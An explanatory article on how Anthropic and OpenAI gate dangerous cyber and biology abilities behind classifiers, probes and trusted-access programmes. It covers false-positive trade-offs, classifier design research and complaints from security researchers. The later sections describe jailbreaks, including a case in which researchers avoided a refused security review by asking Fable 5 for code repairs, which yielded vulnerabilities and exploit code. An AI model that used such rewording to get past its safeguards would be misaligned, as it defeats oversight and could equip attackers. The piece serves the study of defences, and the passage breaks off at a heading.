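# How robust are the filters that separate a public AI model from its restricted version?

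## One model, two levels of access

Some AI developers release their strongest language models at two levels of access. The public version gives no help with a few dangerous subjects, chiefly cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a small number of vetted organisations get a version that does. The clearest example is from the US company Anthropic, which in June 2026 launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both are the same model, but software around Fable 5 checks each exchange and intervenes when the subject is on a restricted list. Mythos 5 runs with parts of that software switched off.

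The restricted abilities are dual use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. To learn how serious a flaw in its software is, a security team will try to break in through it, as a thief would. Refusing everyone would leave defenders without help, but serving everyone would also equip thieves. With two levels of access, the developer can decide whom to help based on who they are when it can check, and on what they ask when it can't. Filtering requests matters more than checking identity, because anyone who gets past the public model's filter can use abilities meant only for the developer's partners.

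### Training a model to refuse, and the layers around it

A language model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what text the model produces in response to any given text. During pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In the process, the model learns facts and skills, including a good deal about chemistry and how software breaks. During post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights further, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers, until the model behaves like an assistant. This training also rewards the model for refusing harmful requests.

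Training a model against harmful answers changes what it tends to do but leaves most of what it knows in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports measuring dangerous biology abilities partly with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked this training. That version could do the dangerous work that the finished assistant would mostly decline. Outsiders who use a jailbreak, which is any way of using a model that gets past its safeguards, are trying to get the same result from the finished assistant.

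Because trained refusals can fail, developers add further safeguards around the model. A classifier is a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a forbidden category. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe adds little computation. Classifiers and probes are both content-based safeguards, which allow or block an exchange based on what its text says, regardless of who is asking. When one of them blocks a request, the developer can return a refusal or use a fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model.

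Monitoring works more slowly. The developer stores conversations for a time and searches them for patterns that aren't visible in a single exchange, such as one user spreading an attack over many requests. Account checks cover details about the user, such as a verified identity, an employer or a stated purpose. A trusted access programme uses these checks to vet users and gives those who pass a version of the model with some safeguards lifted.

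### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ

Mythos 5 runs without certain filters, but it has the same weights and post-training as Fable 5, so it still has its trained refusals. Anthropic tested both versions on plainly harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error.

Those filters are classifiers for four subjects. The cybersecurity classifier covers building exploits (working methods of attacking through a software flaw) and other stages of an intrusion, such as scouting a network and moving through it. It deliberately blocks dual-use work. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had for some time blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, and at the launch of Fable 5 it extended the block to most requests in either science. A third classifier looks for distillation,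 which is training one model on another model's answers so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. The fourth covers the development of frontier language models, including pretraining pipelines and AI chip design. Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up rival developers with weaker safeguards.

The cybersecurity filter works in two steps. A probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags as suspicious to a trained classifier, itself a language model. The filter then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, therefore runs only on flagged traffic and never checks exchanges that the probe misses. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added variants that imitate known jailbreak types and attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave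 extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many turns, because it expects large-scale abuse to take that form.

A blocked request in the Claude apps goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic reported in its launch post that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback and that it had tuned the classifiers to err on the side of blocking.

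Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, with the cyber filter lifted, to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. It also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cyber filter still on. The restricted version is therefore several versions, each without the filters for the subject in which Anthropic has vetted the user. Anthropic keeps traffic from all of these versions and from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks that run across many requests.

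### What the filter holds back

If the filter works as designed, a would-be attacker using Fable 5 gets the abilities of Opus 4.8. The protection it adds is then the difference in ability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic measured on several hacking tests with Mythos 5's safeguards off.

The largest gap appeared in a test on version 147 of the Firefox browser. Each model received 50 categories of known crashes and had to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The test environment lacked some of the real browser's defences. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but could not then use it to run its own code.

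| Test | What the figure counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Trials ending in a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Share of 16 steps toward a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model could at least write to memory it should not reach | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is much smaller further down the table on CyberGym, where the model only has to trigger a flaw that someone has already found and described. The public fallback is nearly as good as the restricted model there, so the filter mainly blocks help with turning a known flaw into a working attack. The risk at that step is real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an early version of Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish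 in 6 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

ExploitBench also provides initial evidence of how often the filter flags attempts to write exploits. In the benchmark, the model receives a flawed build of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and is asked to write an exploit for it. Anthropic tested 41 flaws five times each under two conditions, for a total of 410 episodes of up to 300 turns. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the episodes, after 27 turns on average.

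The early part of such a task probably goes largely on reading code and triggering the crash, so the 27 turns should not all be counted as exploit building. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in a set of cyber tests where blocked requests had no fallback. A late flag can also be reasonable for a filter that assesses a conversation as it grows, since reading source code looks much the same whatever comes after it.

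The delay shows that the filter usually does not stop this kind of work at the first message, even when the task openly asks for an exploit. The stronger model does some work before the flag. How much that matters depends on what it has produced by then, and an average of 27 turns could reflect many quick flags and a few very late ones. A short task might be over before a flag arrives. No one in these tests was trying to hide what they were doing. Anthropic concluded from the tests that Fable 5 gives no uplift in cybersecurity over Opus 4.8, where uplift means what a user can do with a model beyond what other available tools already allow. That conclusion holds for users who do not try to evade the filter, but whether it holds for those who do depends on how well the filter resists attack, which is a separate measurement.

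No single pair of percentages measures the gap in biology. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise that pointed the other way, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. The task was benign and the groups were tiny, so the result is only suggestive, but it helps to explain why Anthropic first blocked nearly all of biology instead of trying to pick out the dangerous part.

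### OpenAI's version of trusted access

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built a similar arrangement from a pilot it began in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented the pilot together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's strongest model for hacking tasks. OpenAI later named the programme Daybreak and split it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue users get the general model, at that time GPT-5.6 Sol, with adjusted safeguards. Red users get a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further on exploit development and which outperforms Sol at it.

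Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, in testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2% for the Blue version and 1.5% for the public Sol. Passing the checks for Blue, the lower tier, therefore made almost no difference for this class of request. The checks are fairly heavy. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* lists identity verification, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations, with hardware security keys compulsory for individual accounts from September 2026.

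Separate training limits what an attacker gains from a bypass. Someone who defeats every filter on Fable 5 has Mythos 5, or something very close to it. Someone who defeated the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had Sol's own hacking ability, but not the extra skill trained into the Cyber model. That advantage shrinks as the general model improves, and it had shrunk by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of its risk framework for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

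OpenAI therefore limited access to some of Astra's functions. Before the release, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced ones. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version helped with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked the creation of exploits. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more dual-use requests when the company has flagged the user as a possible high risk. This combines the two kinds of sorting, since the same request can get different answers depending on the account that sends it.

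### The arrangements at the end of 2026

Both companies have since moved on to newer models. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, later restored them with an improved classifier, and has kept the basic design through two further versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published by Anthropic on 9 November, describes the two as still sharing one underlying model. Organisations now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. The life sciences program was narrower at first. When version 5.1 was current, R&D World described it as open by invitation to selected US organisations.

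The list of blocked subjects has changed more than the design. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. That was a sensible restriction to relax if the CyberGym figures are a guide, because the weaker model was already nearly as good at a related task. Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology and AI development requests go to the newer Opus 5, while flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked with no fallback. The classifiers also check everything the model reads,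 including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

The models below Mythos have been catching up. On a test of rediscovering publicly recorded software flaws, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards. On a protein design task, the scores are 85.1% and 82.6%. These tests differ from those of June, so the gaps are not directly comparable. Still, if an Opus model without safeguards comes this close to Mythos, the filter on Fable is no longer enough by itself to restrict access to these capabilities. Opus 5.5 also has its own safeguards and verification route.

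OpenAI introduced a successor to its specialised model on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets, with access through Daybreak. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra twelve days later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that paying subscribers and software developers could use it at once. By version number at least, the specialised model is now older than the public one.

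### Leaving the ability out

A developer could also try to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability. This approach appeals to companies that publish their weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers. One way to do this is to remove texts on the dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining.

This may do little to prevent hacking, because much of the skill probably does not come from texts about attacks. A model that understands how programs manage memory and can work patiently through a large body of code has most of what it needs to break a program. Removing that knowledge would also remove much of what makes the model useful for programming. The approach may work better in biology, where dangerous work depends more on specialised facts, but models can develop abilities there without being trained for them too. Anthropic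 had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet they did better at it than models built specially for work on proteins.

Successful removal has an advantage over any filter, because clever wording cannot unlock an ability that the model does not have. But it also takes the ability away from everyone, including security teams, so a trusted access programme could not offer it to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to keep the ability in the model and restrict who can use it.

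## What the filter decides, and where it draws the line

A classifier gives each exchange a score that estimates how likely it is to fall in a forbidden category. An exchange is the user's request plus whatever the model has written in reply so far. The developer chooses a threshold, and the software blocks any exchange that scores above it.

Such a filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a classifier whose scores separate the two groups more cleanly.

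The developer's written policy sets out in ordinary language what the model may and may not help with, and so determines what counts as an error. The classifier learned from examples labelled according to this policy, rather than consulting it for each request, and it applies the policy imperfectly. Users can therefore be blocked for different reasons. The filter on Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, because the policy forbids that work on the public model. Only a change of policy would help the tester. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug is blocked when the classifier misclassifies the request, which better training would make less common.

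### Why most blocks can be wrong

Harmful requests are probably a tiny share of what people send to a public model, so even an accurate filter will be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. A hypothetical service might receive 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Each day it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 0.94% of its blocks are correct.

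Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 5%, and the filter then catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. It now also blocks about 500,000 harmless requests a day, so only one block in 5,000 is correct. The lower threshold stops four more harmful requests but blocks 490,000 more harmless ones, which is more than 120,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

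A filter that is nearly always wrong when it fires may still be worth using if one harmful request could lead to a serious attack and a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model. Punishing users for a single flag is harder to justify, because nearly all the accounts a developer closed that way would belong to innocent people.

An average rate is also a poor guide to how often a particular user will be blocked, because false positives cluster around the forbidden subjects. A person asking for recipes may never see a block, while a security engineer may see them all day. If the errors fell at random, someone sending 100 harmless requests a day would have about a 10% chance of at least one block at the 0.1% rate, and would almost certainly get one at 5%. Because of this clustering, Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, is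 a poor guide to what security staff experience. It also isn't a false positive rate, because it counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct blocks.

### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic's current filters follow a method from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed content included explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers found that the classifier would refuse too much unless the constitution also spelled out what was allowed.

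A helpful-only model then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in many forms. They add imitation jailbreaks and automated attacks, as Anthropic later did for the cyber classifiers, and ordinary harmless requests. Because models write most of the training data, the team can change a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for people to collect real cases.

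The 2025 system used two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checked the request, and the output classifier checked the answer as the main model wrote it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the software cut the answer off once that estimate crossed the threshold.

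To choose the thresholds, the researchers first set limits on false positives. For example, the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, than the unguarded model did. The researchers then tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. Training data could not determine the limits, so the researchers had to judge how much inconvenience users should bear.

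An early prototype, which Anthropic used for a bounty programme, heavily favoured robustness over convenience and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more compute than the model alone. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that increase amounts to only 19 more refusals, and Anthropic did not find it statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, as one would expect if false positives cluster near the forbidden subject.

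Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that a harmful answer could look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. They replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the question. This took 50% more compute than the old design.

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller model in front of the larger one to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total. They could set the smaller model's threshold low because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but does not block anyone.

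They then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The researchers calculated that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable weights) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. During training they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag.

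The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone. However, its errors overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' errors overlapped with each other, so the combination worked better than either part. In the final system, every exchange that the probe flags goes to a classifier, and the software computes

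final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The final system and the three designs that led to it compare as follows:

| Design | Compute, relative to separate checks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model first, larger one on flagged traffic | 27.8% | 0.036% |
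| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra compute fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%, and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table suggests a smaller drop in refusals, of about a third, because the older design refused 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it for their own comparison. The new system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The saving in compute is large on either comparison.

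These classifiers screened for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about. The cyber filter on Fable 5 has the same two-stage structure, but its rules forbid much everyday professional work, so the 0.05% figure is a poor estimate of how often the filter blocks legitimate users.

### Predicting how well a probe will work

Each new model needs a new probe because its activations differ from the previous model's. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether a developer can predict how good the probe will be. They trained probes on 20 models with up to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and one million labelled examples. The six tasks included recognising harmful requests inside publicly known jailbreaks.

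They measured error as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example below a randomly chosen harmless one. (In the usual notation this is 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives at every threshold.) Guessing gives an error of 0.5. With enough labels, the error settled at a floor that depended on the size of the model:

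E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted to each family of models and each task. For telling false statements from true ones with the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest model needed 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to the floor, while the largest needed 240. Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

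If the pattern continues beyond 72 billion parameters, stronger models would be easier to monitor through their own activations, which would help developers. But this measure of error summarises performance over all possible thresholds, while a public filter needs a threshold that blocks very few harmless requests. Two probes with the same overall error can perform quite differently at that threshold. The size of the errors is also not a direct forecast for real traffic, because Wu and Wei deliberately built their examples as pairs differing in only a few words, which makes them harder to tell apart than most requests.

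### The four categories of cyber use

After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the policy behind its cyber classifiers, along with a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity. The policy sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
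| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

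Anthropic classifies an activity as prohibited when it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, but judges the potential harm too great.

The high-risk category consists largely of work that security professionals do. According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from a break-in in who does the work and what authorisation they have. A filter that judges only the text cannot verify a claim of authorisation, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for the public and makes exceptions through trusted access.

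One rule in this category is especially hard to turn into a classifier. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, but allow searches for easier ones. If two users sent the same request about two similar-looking programs, the correct decision would depend on which flaws each program contained and what those other models could find at the time. The classifier can look for signs of difficulty in the text, but it has to decide before anyone knows what the search will find.

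The precautionary blocks in the third row are most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic therefore sets the score threshold lower than it would to block only requests that are probably harmful. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only requests that were nearly harmless.

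Anthropic further widened the range of requests it blocks in June. The US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and said the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

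### Source code and compiled programs

Searching for vulnerabilities, the flaws through which someone could attack a program, is the hardest activity to classify because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. Anthropic agrees with a long-standing view among security professionals that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But it blocks automatically generating exploits, because an attacker can sometimes build one from a public report or a published fix.

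Anthropic lets Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine instructions that computers run. Anthropic reasons that people who search binaries are more often attackers without access to the source. A company can usually give the model the source code of its own products, while an outsider attacking commercial software often has only the binary.

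The rule gets some cases wrong in both directions. Anyone, including attackers, can download the source code of open-source software. Defenders have legitimate reasons to examine binaries, such as when a hospital wants to check a device whose manufacturer will not share its code. Anthropic accepts that it blocks some harmless work of this kind. The rule's practical advantage is that a classifier can probably tell source code from a binary much more reliably than it can tell a defender from an attacker.

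As with CyberGym, Anthropic's tests of the newer models suggest that the public gains little dangerous ability from the change. The company gave each model hundreds of starting points in open-source projects and asked it to find a flaw and then develop it towards an attack. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw that crashed the program in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, which was already public, did so in 79.4%. The models differed in the later steps, where Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution on 17 targets and Opus 5 on 4. A filter that blocks exploit development but allows searches of source code fits these results well.

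Demonstrating a flaw falls between finding it and exploiting it. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these centred on Fable's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw is real. Security teams often use such code to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote on her blog that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. By September, Anthropic's policy allowed Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, which is close to the behaviour that caused alarm in June.

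### Complaints about blocked work

Security researchers began complaining within days of Fable 5's launch, and cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) collected several cases. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said that Fable broke off a conversation with a notice about cybersecurity or biology. Researchers reported blocks even on requests to read a blog post, and another researcher was blocked when asking for a code review. Matt Suiche, a longtime security professional, said that a request to write secure code could trigger the fallback, as if good programming practice were security work. He suspected that the filter relied heavily on keywords.

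A trade press article, *False Positives*, likewise lists "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" as words that could set off a block when they appeared in a prompt or a project's files. Such words are common in harmless code, and "unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust. These reports do not prove that the classifier matches keywords, because a trained model with a threshold set low for safety could produce the same pattern. A word that appears often in forbidden examples raises the model's score, and a small rise may be enough to cross that threshold.

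Anthropic classes secure coding and fixing known flaws as benign, so complaints about how the filter handles them concern the classifier and the margin rather than the policy.

Other users objected to different filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of the model's strictness. AI researchers were angrier about the filter on developing language models, which at launch lowered the quality of answers without telling the user. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called the concentration of such abilities "net negative for humanity". After about a day of protest, Anthropic replaced the hidden reduction with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. The visible switch also matters for false positives, because users who do not know the filter has fired cannot report the mistake or take the question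 elsewhere.

Anthropic has replied that it expected the frustration and chose to accept it. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Suiche, despite his complaints, also thought it better to block too much at first and relax the limits later.

Anthropic cut the biology filter's blocks by 85% by rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. This mainly helped students and people asking about health. Professional researchers gained much less, because dual-use fields such as toxicology remain blocked. That line is awkward because research on toxins can also lead to medicines. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating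 toxic components of snake venom.

The cyber filter has improved less. Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive conversations from real security-related conversations with earlier models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic kept the safety margin wide because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so the share of harmless requests blocked may rise again with each stronger model unless the classifiers improve as quickly. For security work that Fable 5.1 blocks, Anthropic recommended using the weaker Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program.

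## Rewording: when the text does not show the purpose

A user can reword a request to get past a filter in two ways. The first is to disguise a forbidden request so that it no longer resembles the examples the classifier was trained on. More training can help the classifier recognize such requests and miss fewer of them. The second is to ask openly for work that sounds legitimate but whose result also serves a forbidden purpose. This is a harder problem, because an honest user might have written exactly the same words.

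### Disguised requests

A disguised request keeps its forbidden meaning, and a specialist who read the whole exchange would see what the user wanted. The main model must also work out that meaning to give a useful answer. The text therefore contains enough information for a correct decision, but the filter has failed to use it. The developer can retrain the classifier with examples of the disguise. Checking the answer as well as the request also helps, because a disguised request may still produce a plainly harmful answer.

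Newer models resist known methods better. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue kept by the AI security group 0DIN worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last drop may be partly due to incomplete testing, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, and Hall treats 11 as a minimum. Developers can also train against known methods most easily, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models resist new ones.

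Outside testers can find weaknesses that the developer has missed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have done this for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company used the blind spots they found to make targeted improvements to its filters.

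CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that a classifier learns an approximate boundary between forbidden and allowed text from a limited set of examples. Better examples bring that boundary closer to the one the developer intended, but no classifier gets every new case right.

### The argument from hidden purpose

A programmer who asks a model to repair a program is also asking it to find the program's faults. If one is a security flaw, the repair shows where it was. Someone who plans to attack the program could therefore ask for a repair openly and truthfully, leaving out only what they will do with the result.

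This suggests a general argument about content-based safeguards:

1. The filter decides on the basis of the text alone.
2. People with opposite purposes can send the same text.
3. The filter gives the same text the same score, and so treats all of its senders alike.

When honest and dishonest users send the same text, no threshold can separate them, so the filter must either block some honest users or admit some dishonest ones. The same is true when their texts differ only in ways unrelated to purpose, because even a better classifier cannot use those differences to sort the senders.

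The best that a filter can do with such a text is to estimate *p*, the share of its senders who mean harm. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for the same kind of repair and 10 of them are attackers, so that *p* is 0.001. Even a perfect estimate of *p* would not show which 10 they are. The developer still has to decide about the whole group, and blocking it does more good than harm only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

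*H* is the extra harm an average attacker does with the answer, and *C* is the harm a block does to an average honest user. With *p* at 0.001, *H* must be more than 999 times *C* to justify a block. For help with an attack on a hospital network, it could easily be that large. But *H* includes only harm the attacker could not have done without this model, so it is close to zero if other tools give the same answer, however bad the attacker's intentions. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was in effect about the size of *H*.

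### What context, margins and identity checks add

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because requests rarely arrive alone and the rest of the conversation often reveals their purpose. Someone who maintains a program will probably go on to test the repair and release a new version, while an intruder may ask for an exploit and then for help moving through someone else's network. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter commentary by mtslive, argues that careful wording might get one forbidden answer out of Fable 5, but that a long automated attack would be much harder to hide. Its example is a 32-step simulated takeover of a company network, which the UK AI Security Institute uses as a test. Mythos models also differ most from weaker ones in long attacks of this kind, so context helps most against the most dangerous uses.

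Context helps the filter less when an attacker needs the model for only part of the work. Someone who only needs to know where a flaw is can get that answer and do the rest by hand or with another model. The part of the work that would have revealed the purpose then never passes through the filter.

A dishonest user can also make up context, such as permission from a system's owner. A large amount of a company's unpublished code is better evidence, because an outsider would have trouble obtaining it. Open-source software doesn't provide even that evidence, since attackers and maintainers have the same files.

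All three premises still hold with a wider safety margin. The wider margin favours blocking, so the filter stops more attackers but also more honest users. That is reasonable when *H* is large. But when the margin covers a task as common as repairing code, the filter blocks many honest users, because nearly everyone who asks for it has an ordinary reason.

Identity checks give the developer information that the text lacks, so the first premise no longer holds. Trusted access programmes and the account flags that OpenAI uses with GPT-6 Astra both rely on such information. When defenders and attackers describe their work in the same way, only this kind of information can distinguish them.

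However, vetting takes time and favours people who work for recognised organisations. An independent programmer who maintains widely used software may need the model as much as a bank's security team does, but have fewer documents to prove it. Vetting can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) mentions that in April unauthorised outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. Even a vetted person may misuse their access.

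The argument therefore applies only to short tasks that both attackers and defenders need, when the developer does not know who is asking. A public model receives many such requests.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers tested a task of this kind soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked for repairs instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, through several manual steps.

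Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities this way. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the findings to the government. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

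### The directive of 12 June

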